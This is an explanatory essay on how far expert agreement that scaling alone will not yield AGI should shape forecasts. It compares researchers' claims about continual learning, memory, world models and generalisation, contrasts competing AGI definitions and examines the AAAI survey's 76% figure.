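# How reliable is expert agreement as evidence about AI's technical path?

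## What are experts claiming when they say that scaling is not enough?

Scaling an AI model means improving it with more computing power, data and parameters while keeping the basic method the same. Scaling accounts for much of AI's progress over the past decade, but many researchers say it will not by itself produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly defined as AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all mental work. They name many of the same missing abilities: memory, continual learning, reasoning, planning, search, and an internal model of the world. Their predicted dates for AGI overlap much less.

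When experts agree that "scaling is not enough," how much their agreement should change a forecast depends on what they mean. They may be making a claim about today's systems, what general intelligence requires, the limits of a research method, or how long the remaining work will take, and each of these claims has to be judged on different evidence.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts these weights, which make up nearly all of the model's parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network huge quantities of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At every position the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training algorithm changes the weights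 to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. It does this by lowering the loss, which is the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). The loss at a position is about 0.69 if the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, and about 0.11 if it gives it nine tenths. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

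The result is a foundation model, which developers then adapt in post-training. Some post-training continues the same kind of training on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces an answer, a reward signal scores it, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

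Reinforcement learning with automatic checks has been central to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer and use more computation at answer time. The *International AI Safety Report* compares a reasoning model with one that answers at once, using a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The model that answered at once chose a sugar cube and interpreted each line to fit that answer. The reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, found that two of them fitted badly, and chose the coffee bean.

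Computing power for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, by the same report's figures. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei* (February 2026) that scores on reinforcement-learning tasks rise log-linearly with training time. This means that if multiplying training time by ten adds ten points to a score, adding another ten points requires multiplying it by ten again.

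Experts disagree about what "scaling" means. In the narrow sense it means larger models and longer pre-training, but Amodei uses it far more broadly. He told Patel that he still holds a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, that only a handful of things matter: raw computing power, the quantity, quality and breadth of data, the length of training, an objective that can keep absorbing more of all this, and a couple of technical conditions that keep the computation stable. Reinforcement learning supplies another such objective, so reasoning models are a product of scaling in his sense, though they depart from it in the narrow sense. The *International AI Safety Report* attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and answer-time computation and less to model size alone. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, makes the distinction even less clear. He told the journalist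 Alex Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that scaling up "also involves innovation".

### The abilities in dispute

**Memory** can be stored in three places. Suppose a user tells an assistant on Monday that she is allergic to peanuts. Her sentence is in the context window, the text that the model can read at once, until the conversation ends. Software around the model can save the sentence in a file and add it to the context window again on Friday, which is external storage. Or the developer can change the model's weights so that it no longer needs the reminder. Researchers who say that AI lacks memory often mean this last kind. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he wants something deeper than a user's data in the context window, a technique that changes the model itself over time.

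An experiment on small models shows how differently these arrangements can perform. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) invented facts, such as a metal named zorvathine that melts when cooled below −10 °C, and trained a four-billion-parameter model on twenty of them, one after another. The unmodified model gave an acceptable answer to 91% of questions when the fact was in its prompt. After all twenty rounds of training, the trained model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts when its training had repeated a single statement of each fact, and 46% when it had used 24 varied examples per fact. The gap is smaller than it looks because the 91% comes from more lenient grading, which accepts any answer that states the fact. The loss of old knowledge through new training is called catastrophic forgetting.

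Two other results complicate this diagnosis. Whether a model retained a fact depended mostly on how the researchers taught it later facts. Switching those later facts to varied examples raised accuracy on the earlier one by about 38 percentage points. Also, when a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, the statement itself typically kept about two thirds of the probability it had gained in training, so some of the knowledge that looked erased was still there but the model could no longer use it. How much of this carries over to the largest models is unknown.

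**Continual learning** is lasting learning from experience after the main training has ended. Patel's example is a video editor who becomes far more valuable over six months by learning his tastes and his audience's. Deployed language models do not improve this way. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) says that the provider updates the model centrally every few weeks or months, and that individual conversations do not change the weights. The term overlaps with memory. A forum post, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, notes that Hassabis sometimes seems to use "long-term memory" for the same thing. Anyone counting the gaps that experts name can therefore count one gap twice, or miss an agreement because the experts use different words.

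*Measuring progress toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind post (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), defines **reasoning** as drawing valid conclusions through logical inference. The riddle above is a small example. Few people now deny that models do some reasoning, but they disagree about how reliably models do it and how widely they can apply it. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, most of the evidence for gains from reasoning techniques comes from mathematics and programming. A machine can check answers in those fields much more easily than in law or management.

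**Search** means trying alternatives and comparing them. The standard example is Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind combined with neural networks in AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go. Starting from the current position, the program follows promising moves down a tree of possible continuations, adds a new position at the end of the branch, estimates who would win from there, and uses that estimate to update its rating of every move on the path. It repeats this many times, exploring the moves that keep looking good more often, and then plays the move it has explored most. A reasoning model also compares alternatives when it weighs a pencil against a coffee bean, but it does so in prose and without an explicit tree. Whether today's models "lack search" depends partly on whether this kind of comparison counts as search.

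**Planning over several time scales** means using a distant goal to decide what to do this year and this afternoon. Hassabis gave Kantrowitz the example of spending four years on a degree to get a better job in ten. A failed exam then changes the plan for the term, but not necessarily for the decade. In the evidence that the *International AI Safety Report* gathered up to December 2025, software agents (models with tools and some freedom to act) were weak at this. They often lost track of long tasks, and a pop-up advertisement could derail them.

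A **world model** is an internal model that a system uses to predict what will happen next, including the results of its own actions. A robot waiter with a good world model would predict that a sharp turn will send the glasses off the tray. Hassabis sees video generators as a step towards world models, because a program that produces ten or twenty seconds of realistic footage must have captured something about how liquids and objects behave. But the waiter also needs to predict how the scene will differ if it turns left or right.

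These abilities depend on one another. A world model makes predictions, and search compares them to produce a plan. Several gaps on an expert's list might therefore close with a single advance or persist because of a single obstacle.

### Four claims in one sentence

Four claims tend to travel together under the sentence "scaling is not enough". Continual learning will serve as the example for all of them.

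| Claim | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Today's systems do not keep learning from experience. | A current system that gets durably better at a job by doing it |
| Necessity | AGI requires continual learning. | A system that meets the agreed definition of AGI without it |
| Insufficiency | Scaling current methods will not supply it. | A larger model, trained by the same methods, that has it |
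| Timing | Researchers will solve it by 2030. | The end of 2030 without a solution |

Amodei accepts much of the diagnosis but doubts that fixing the problem is necessary. He granted to Patel that what a model picks up from its context is weaker and shorter-lived than what a person learns on the job. But he thinks that very broad training plus long contexts "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. His evidence is programming, where a new engineer may need six months to learn a company's code, whereas a model reads the code into its context and starts work. Patel replied that code is a special case because it is already a written record of what the job requires, and few other occupations have one. For example, much of what his video editor learns has never been written down. This point is central to their disagreement, and it can be tested before AGI by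 looking at how well models perform in jobs with little written knowledge.

An expert can also agree that AGI needs continual learning but think that scaling is enough, because longer contexts and more training will deliver that ability. Experts who think scaling is not enough can still expect AGI soon. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence but calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. In January 2026, Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he leaned towards the view that scaling will need help, and at the time he expected AGI in five to ten years. By October he expected it in two to three, as he said in a profile carried in Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

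The tests in the table are harder to apply than they look. A model's score depends on the prompt and the examples, so a failure shows only that one system failed in one set-up. An assistant with a file of notes may pass a memory test that the bare model fails, so experts who diagnose a lack of memory need to specify which one they mean.

A single failure at today's scale does very little to show that scaling is not enough. The trend across model sizes is more informative, and if performance stays flat as models grow, that is some evidence that further scaling will not help. But even a flat trend can mislead, because models may improve for other reasons. The *International AI Safety Report* recounts that language models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. This improvement required neither a larger model nor a new architecture.

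### "One or two more breakthroughs"

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs", such as continual learning, better memory, longer or more efficient context windows, and better long-term reasoning and planning. Other researchers use similar phrases. Hassabis rejects the stronger claim that language models are a dead end. He is sure that foundation models will be a key component of AGI, but leaves open whether they will be the only one.

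The phrase doesn't specify how large an advance has to be to count as a breakthrough. According to a third-party summary of another interview, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, Hassabis called for "transformer-level" breakthroughs. The transformer is the network architecture behind most leading models, so that would be a high standard. Reasoning models probably don't meet it, because they generally keep the transformer and the old pre-training and add reinforcement learning and longer computation. A researcher who said in 2023 that reasoning needed a breakthrough could cite these models and claim to have been right. A colleague who said scaling would be enough could do the same by counting reinforcement learning as scaling, even if the two agreed on every fact about the systems.

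Smaller advances can also be hard to classify as scaling or as new methods. The rise from 1% to 46% in the experiment by O'Neill and colleagues came from better training data, with the same model and architecture. Amodei includes data quality in his list of what matters, so he could count that as scaling, while someone else could call it a new method. Experts disagree more directly about context windows. Hassabis puts them among the things that may need a breakthrough, while Amodei told Patel that long contexts are an engineering problem, not a research problem. If a laboratory released a model next year that could use a hundred million tokens well, each could take it as confirming his own view.

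The claim that scaling is not enough can be tested only if it specifies a method, a task and a date. An example would be that, before 2029, no model whose weights stay fixed after release will do a video editor's work as well as a person with six months in the job. Experts seldom state the claim this precisely, so counts of how many of them "agree" are vague too.

### What counts as AGI

The necessity and timing claims both contain the word AGI, which has no standard measure. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, write that no clear framework exists for measuring progress toward AGI, and they propose one that divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including learning, memory and reasoning. Burnell and Kelly hypothesise that these faculties will be important, which is a weaker claim than calling them necessary.

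Hassabis sets a very high bar for AGI. He told Kantrowitz that it must have all human cognitive capabilities, including the highest creativity, so that it could produce a new theory of physics or found a new genre of art. He adds the physical intelligence that athletes display. He has also proposed an "Einstein test". According to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) instead gives a cut-off of 1901 and Einstein's 1905 discoveries as the target.

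The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of experts and skilled forecasters, defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour, so it could use up to $250 of computation on work that would take $50 of an analyst's time. This definition appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), but a footnote on the same page instead describes AGI as a system that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

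A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. It could meet LEAP's without ever proposing a new physical theory, since a physicist at the 90th percentile may never propose one and the definition exempts a tenth of the tasks in each job. It could also meet LEAP's without being able to control a body. A machine that rediscovered relativity and did everything else on Hassabis's list would fail LEAP's test if it cost twenty times as much as a person, or if its owner kept it off the market.

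The choice of definition also changes which abilities are necessary. Hassabis's definition includes physical skill, so some model of how objects move is close to a requirement, while a system might do LEAP's non-physical tasks with a much poorer model. LEAP's definition may require continual learning more than Hassabis's does, because outperforming experienced professionals in every office occupation probably involves learning the habits of a particular workplace. A model with fixed weights could in principle pass Hassabis's Einstein test in one very long session.

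## Which abilities do leading researchers say are missing?

In interviews and talks from 2025 and 2026, researchers complain most often that language models stop learning once developers release them. They also say that models need far more data than people do and can't predict what will happen in the physical world. Despite such gaps, Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expect extensions of today's methods to get most or all of the way to AGI.

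### Learning after release

Hassabis told an audience in New Delhi on 18 February 2026 that models are "kind of frozen and put out into the world", according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). He wants systems that learn from experience as they work and adapt to their users and tasks, Sharma reports in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*. In April he gave the start-up investor Y Combinator a similar list of shortcomings, including memory and elementary reasoning errors, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

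Demis Hassabis had already named most of this list in an interview, apparently from January 2025. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* quotes him as listing reasoning, long-term memory, the ability to invent hypotheses, and hierarchical planning (breaking a plan into steps and those steps into smaller ones). His account of what is missing has barely changed since then.

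To improve continual learning, Hassabis would like to combine foundation models with methods from DeepMind's game-playing programs. He told Kantrowitz that the company's best work in this area was AlphaZero, which taught itself board games by playing against itself, and that a related Go program also built on what it had already learned. But he concedes that games are much easier than the real world. A game has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of rounds and score every one. An assistant learning how its owner likes her travel booked has only a few trips a year to learn from, and the only feedback may be a complaint.

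Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, agrees with Hassabis that AI still lacks the ability to learn from experience. Around the time of Google's May 2026 developer conference, he named both this and the ability to produce real breakthroughs as missing, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026). He also said he would probably have called today's models AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years ago.

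Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, made the same complaint on Patel's podcast in October 2025. He said that nobody can just tell a model something and expect it to remember. He compared the context window to a person's working memory. During sleep, he suggested, people turn the day's experience into something more lasting, a step that models lack.

Sutton gives a more theoretical reason, which he and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, explained in a 2026 conversation with Sequoia Capital. They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any mind inside it. An agent can therefore hold only a rough approximation of the world, and it has to keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is in. More training before release can't remove this need, because nobody knows in advance which part that will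 be. Javed gives the example of a drone that steers by echolocation. Engineers could train it on synthetic data (examples that a program generates), but only after an expert had worked out what the right data would look like. A drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need this work done first.

Their remedy has two parts, both aimed at catastrophic forgetting. Ordinary training uses backpropagation to calculate how changing each weight would change the error, then moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it. Sutton wants each weight to have its own step size, which the system learns as it trains. Most weights would then barely move when a new example arrives, so the network would retain old knowledge. The second part is an algorithm called continual backprop. A network normally gets random weights only at the start, and training gradually reduces their variety.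 Continual backprop keeps adding units with random weights, so the network always has units available for learning new concepts. Ordinary training then shows which of them are useful.

Sutton says he hopes to combine these methods in the next couple of years, so his proposed solution to forgetting is still a prediction. Javed adds that developers would have to train a new language model from scratch rather than apply the methods to an existing one, because the system must learn how to learn while it acquires knowledge.

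Javed also concedes an exception to the claim that models don't learn after release. Cursor, a code editor, updates the weights of its autocomplete model using data from its many users. This works because the company can gather a large batch of examples before each update. It doesn't let one programmer teach her own copy something that the other users don't want. The accurate, narrower claim is therefore that no widely used model learns durably from one person's or one machine's stream of experience.

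### Learning from less

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, considers a different gap the most fundamental, which is models' weakness at generalising, or applying what they have learned to cases they haven't seen. In the interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025, he said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". His example is a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when she points this out, it brings back the first one. Yet the same model does very well on hard programming tests.

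Sutskever compares two students to explain how models can score well on tests yet be less useful in practice. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, but he thinks models resemble the first, only more so. Developers train them on every competition problem they can find, then generate more. He suspects that developers also, without quite meaning to, choose reinforcement-learning tasks that resemble the published tests, because they want good scores on release day. If the skills learned from those tasks transfer poorly to other work, the scores will exaggerate how useful the model is.

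Sutskever also sees an inefficiency in reinforcement learning. If a model takes a thousand steps to solve a problem and gets the answer wrong, in the simplest method it learns nothing until the end, when a single score becomes the training signal for every step, good or bad. A value function, which is a learned estimate of how well things are going partway through, can give feedback sooner, just as a chess player who loses a piece for nothing can learn from the mistake before the game ends. Karpathy made the same criticism a month earlier, saying that when a model reaches a right answer by luck, this kind of training also rewards the wrong turns it took on the way. But Sutskever doesn't regard value functions as the missing ingredient, because he thinks developers can do the same things without them, only more slowly.

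His view of scaling follows from this. He calls the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thinks the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". Pre-training data is finite. He says a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but doesn't believe it would transform everything. He was OpenAI's chief scientist for most of what he calls the age of scaling, so he surely knows what scaling can do. His own remedy is harder to assess. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) notes that his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion and that little else is known about it.

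Sutskever's and Hassabis's complaints overlap, though they use different terms. In New Delhi, Hassabis spoke of "jagged intelligence", meaning that systems win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but fail at elementary mathematics when a question is phrased in a certain way. A human expert rarely fails at the easy version of a problem in her own field. Hassabis calls this inconsistency, but he is describing poor generalisation. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that at Davos the month before, Hassabis had also listed learning from just a few examples as a missing ability. Sutskever makes the same point when he says that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply.

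He also connects generalisation to continual learning. In a passage that Kellogg (2025) reposted, he says that a human being isn't an AGI, if AGI means a system that already knows how to do everything, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He describes a superintelligent fifteen-year-old who would know very little at first but would be an eager student. On this view, continual learning is useful only if the system learns quickly. A model that needed ten thousand examples to learn a new employer's filing habits would be of little use in the job, even if it never forgot them.

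### Predicting the physical world

Yann LeCun won a Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for his work on neural networks, and left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs. He thinks language models lack a world model and that no amount of scaling will give them one. At Davos, he said "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence" by training on text alone. He has since repeated the argument in Paris in July and again in September, when he called language models "not a viable path" to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). In Seoul in October, he noted that there are still no robots that can do what a ten-year-old does untrained, or cars that can drive themselves everywhere, though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing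 world model* (2026).

One of LeCun's arguments compares the data a child takes in with the data a language model trains on, using figures given in Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. A typical large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, which at three bytes each comes to 60 terabytes. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in her first four years, and her eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, which makes 16,000 × 3,600 × 2 megabytes, or roughly 115 terabytes. By this count, a four-year-old has taken in more data through sight than the model has through text. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that, at the RAISE Summit in Paris, LeCun concluded that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

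The comparison shows less than it seems to because it counts bytes, however little information they carry. A minute looking at a wall delivers 120 megabytes with almost nothing new in them, whereas a textbook already leaves out most of what doesn't matter. Children born blind miss nearly all of this data and still learn to reason and plan. The argument also applies best to models trained only on text. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that Google designed Gemini from the beginning to handle images and video as well, so a defender of scaling could accept all of LeCun's numbers and conclude that developers should train on more video.

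LeCun replies that predicting video the way language models predict text won't work. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video of a tree in the wind, and a model trained to predict each pixel uses most of its capacity on the leaves. His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). Encoder networks turn both the input so far and what comes next into lists of numbers that summarise them, and a predictor network predicts the second summary from the first. Because training measures the error between summaries instead of pixels, the summaries can leave out the leaves and still record that the tree is standing. Training needs a safeguard, because the encoders could otherwise reduce the error to zero by giving every scene the same summary.

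If the predictor also takes an action as input, the system can use it to plan. The system predicts the outcomes of several possible actions and picks the action whose outcome best fits its goal. LeCun said at Davos that he can't imagine building agents without the ability to predict the consequences of their actions. His evidence is strongest for physical work, where robots lag far behind. It is weaker for office work, since software agents already write code and run it to see what happens, using whatever model of a computer they learned in training.

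Hassabis and Sutton also ask for world models, but they want different things from them. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that world models are essential to AGI because they would let a system plan over long periods, and he treats video generators as a step towards them. Many of those generators produce the pixels that LeCun wants to ignore. Sutton wants an agent to form its own abstractions and learn the consequences of its own actions, at every level from twitching a muscle to catching a flight. He told Sequoia Capital that the field had no instances of learning a model and then planning with it, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions the system has discovered for itself. DeepMind's MuZero is a counterexample to Sutton's original claim, because it learned a model of several games and used it to search for moves.

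Sutton argued in a September 2025 interview (Patel, *Richard Sutton*) that language models have no goal, which is a deeper objection than their lack of a world model. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, and in a model of the world, the right prediction is the one that comes true. A language model only learns what a person would say, so in his view it has no "ground truth" by which to judge what it says and correct itself. When a user says something unexpected, the model isn't surprised in any way that changes it.

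Patel replied that developers can give a model a goal by adding reinforcement learning, and that a model trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a system can calculate the consequences of a step in a proof but has to learn the consequences of an action in the world. This narrows his objection considerably, because a model that can run its code against tests also has a goal and a ground truth during training. The remaining objection is that the learning stops at release and that most real-world tasks have no such tests.

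### Those who expect current methods to be enough

Amodei and Hassabis appeared on stage together at Davos in January 2026. Kahn reports that Amodei predicted AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. Hassabis said that today's systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI. He put the chance of reaching it within the decade at 50%, though not with models built exactly like today's. LeCun, speaking at a separate event, complained that the industry was "completely LLM-pilled", with everyone in Silicon Valley "digging the same trench".

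Amodei told Patel that broad training and long contexts may make up for these gaps. He also argues from trends. *AGI, ASI, A*I*, a blog post that collects researchers' remarks, quotes him as saying that if you eyeball how fast capabilities are increasing, you would expect to get there by 2026 or 2027.

Altman argues similarly, and the post quotes him as saying that everything seen today suggests "it will happen". Kahn reports that Altman has also said AI is already slipping past human-level AGI towards superintelligence. Kantrowitz asked Hassabis about a similar claim, that the world had "whooshed by" AGI, and Hassabis flatly rejected it. Altman and Hassabis were not disputing what any particular model can do, so they seem to disagree mostly about what "AGI" means.

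In October 2025, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Altman set out a plan to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, using better algorithms and letting models compute for much longer on a problem. Pachocki was prepared to devote whole data centres to a single important question. Because it counts on better algorithms, the plan doesn't depend on scaling alone, but it does assume that the improvements will build on today's reasoning models.

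The argument from trends is stronger than critics sometimes allow, because it needs no theory of intelligence. If scores keep rising across many different tasks, whatever is missing hasn't yet prevented the rise. But the trend doesn't show what developers did to produce it. *AGI, ASI, A\*I* points out that some people thought something more was needed when GPT-4 came out, and that reasoning models and tool use then arrived. It asks where the field would be if everyone had said that nothing more was needed. The trend that Amodei extrapolates includes what people achieved by looking for missing pieces, so it is evidence for continued progress rather than for scale alone. The post also quotes John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, who said that "it's hard to know what we need."

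### The statements side by side

The table sorts these positions by the four kinds of claim. "Not stated" means only that the person made no clear claim of that kind in the statements described here.

| | What is missing today | Does AGI need it? | Will scaling supply it? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Continual learning, memory, consistency, long-term planning | Yes | Probably not without one or two breakthroughs | AGI in two to three years (October 2026) |
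| LeCun | A world model that predicts the consequences of actions | Yes | No | Not stated |
| Sutskever | Generalisation as good as a person's | Apparently | A hundredfold increase wouldn't transform everything | An age of research has begun |
| Sutton | Goals, learning from experience, planning with a learned model | Yes | No | Hopes for continual deep learning in a couple of years |
| Karpathy | Continual learning, computer use, fuller use of images and sound | Yes | Not without further research | AGI in about a decade (October 2025) |
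| Vinyals | Learning from experience, real breakthroughs | Implied | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei | Learning on the job is weaker than a person's | Perhaps not | Yes, in his broad sense of scaling | Nobel-level research within two years (January 2026) |
| Altman | Not stated | Not stated | Today's evidence points that way | AGI by the end of the decade |
| Pachocki | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, with better algorithms | Automated researcher by March 2028 |

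The first column shows real agreement. Hassabis, Sutton, Karpathy and Vinyals all say that models can't learn from experience in a lasting way. Sutskever contrasts models with people, who can, and even Amodei concedes that models do it less well than a person. Because Amodei doubts that this gap matters, his concession is stronger evidence that it exists than another critic's statement would be. LeCun is the exception. In his 2026 statements, he focuses on prediction and planning and says little about learning after release, so he doesn't belong among the researchers who call continual learning the main obstacle.

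Some of the agreement also comes from the interviewers' questions, so a tally of how often researchers mention an ability partly measures how often interviewers ask about it. Patel, who interviewed Amodei, Sutskever, Sutton and Karpathy, has long argued that learning on the job is the main thing models lack. He summarises Sutton's position as a claim about learning on the job, but in the interview Sutton keeps returning to goals, and it is Patel who introduces continual learning, saying "You recognize the need for continual learning." Kantrowitz likewise asked Hassabis about models that search the web and don't remember what they find, before Hassabis gave his list. These questions don't make the answers insincere, and Hassabis raised the subject again in New Delhi.

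The researchers agree less about remedies, so the same invention would satisfy some of them and not others. If a new method let a language model update its weights safely every night, Hassabis and Karpathy would presumably be delighted. Sutton would ask what goal the model was pursuing, Sutskever would ask how many examples it needed, and LeCun might well say that it was still the wrong kind of model. Amodei might consider the method convenient but not essential.

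The agreement between Hassabis and LeCun is the most misleading. Kahn's article reports that both men said at Davos that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. LeCun did say that, but Hassabis regards foundation models as a key component of AGI, and in his conversation with Kantrowitz at the same meeting he named LeCun as someone he disagreed with. He also said there was "plenty of headroom" in existing techniques. *AGI, ASI, A\*I* quotes him as describing DeepMind's effort as half scaling and half innovation. If Hassabis is right, the money now going into larger models is paying for part of the final system, whereas if LeCun is right, most of it is paying for useful products and little progress towards AGI. A survey that asked whether scaling is enough would not show this disagreement, because both men would answer no.

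Javed's position lies between LeCun's and Hassabis's, but much nearer to Hassabis's. In Patel's headline, Javed's partner Sutton calls language models a dead end. Javed, however, told Sequoia Capital that pre-training and post-training are both fine and that the only big disagreement is over what happens afterwards. He would still want a new foundation model trained with new algorithms.

### Turning the list into a score

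Interviews don't show how large each gap is. Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues tried to measure the gaps in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). The group of about thirty included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

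To make this testable, they used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides cognition into broad abilities based on decades of human intelligence tests. The paper uses ten: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each ability is worth ten points, split among narrower skills, and the total is a percentage. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 57%.

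GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but neither model earned any points for long-term memory storage, which means taking in new information and still having it in a later session. Hassabis, Sutton and Karpathy all single out this ability, and the paper found no measurable progress on it between two models whose total scores differ by thirty points. Both models scored four out of ten for memory retrieval, which covers recalling knowledge fluently and without making things up.

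The zero depends on not counting long context windows and search tools as storage. The paper calls them "capability contortions", ways of making up for a weakness without removing it, and its storage test is meant to exclude them. Amodei could fairly object that this assumes what he disputes. If an assistant reads its own notes every morning and does the job, an employer may not care whether its weights have changed. The defence is that notes preserve only what someone thought to write down, and the video editor's feel for his audience is hard to put into a file.

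Adding up the scores can also hide a missing ability. A model with full marks in nine abilities and none in storage would score 90% but be unable to remember any colleague it met. The paper acknowledges this and advises readers to look at the whole profile. The equal weights also have little justification, since nothing in the theory shows that auditory processing matters exactly as much as reasoning. Different weights would change the total, but the score for storage would still be zero.

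A human intelligence test also works by sampling. Psychologists can infer a good deal about a person from a few puzzles because people's performance on one kind of task predicts their performance on others. This doesn't hold for jagged models, as Sutskever's programmer found, so an employer can infer less from a model's ten points for mathematics than from a job applicant's. The ten abilities also leave out much of what the researchers above are asking for, including controlling a body, carrying out a plan over several years, and inventing a hypothesis worth testing. A model could therefore score 100% and still fall short of AGI as Hassabis defines it.

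## How many AI researchers share the view that scaling is not enough?

The usual answer is 76%. That is the share of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, who, when asked about AGI, called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield it. AAAI ran the survey for a report on the future of the field, published in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). Interviews with nine well-known people can't show how common a view is, so writers who say that "most AI researchers" doubt scaling usually rely on the survey figure, although it supports a narrower claim.

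### Who answered the AAAI survey

Francesca Rossi, AAAI's president at the time, chose 24 experienced researchers, who worked on the report from summer 2024 to spring 2025. She also wanted the opinion of AAAI's whole community, so the society ran a survey on the report's topics, which 475 people answered. Of these, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment. About a fifth were students. Respondents were mostly in North America (53%), Asia (20%) and Europe (19%). Rossi's introduction gives no response rate, so it doesn't show how closely the 475 resemble the rest of the community.

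Respondents also chose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 31% answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems with bodies), and 36% answered those for AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter on hype. The ethics chapter doesn't give a share, but its percentages suggest that 160 people, or 34% of the sample, answered. For example, 58.75%, 49.38% and 71.88% match, after rounding, 94, 79 and 115 people out of 160.

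The 76% is therefore almost certainly a share of the people who chose the AGI questions. If between 31% and 55% of the sample chose that topic, as with the other topics, then 147 to 261 people answered, and 112 to 199 of them doubted that scaling is enough. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* gave the figure as "76% of 475 respondents", which would be 361 people.

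The smaller group would matter little if it had been chosen at random, since even with 147 answers the sampling error would be only about seven percentage points either way. Self-selection is the bigger problem, and the chapters on embodied AI and on hype both include warnings about it. In the hype chapter, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI matches reality, but people annoyed by hype have an obvious reason to choose that topic. With AGI, the bias could go either way because the topic attracts both enthusiasts and people who think it is a distraction.

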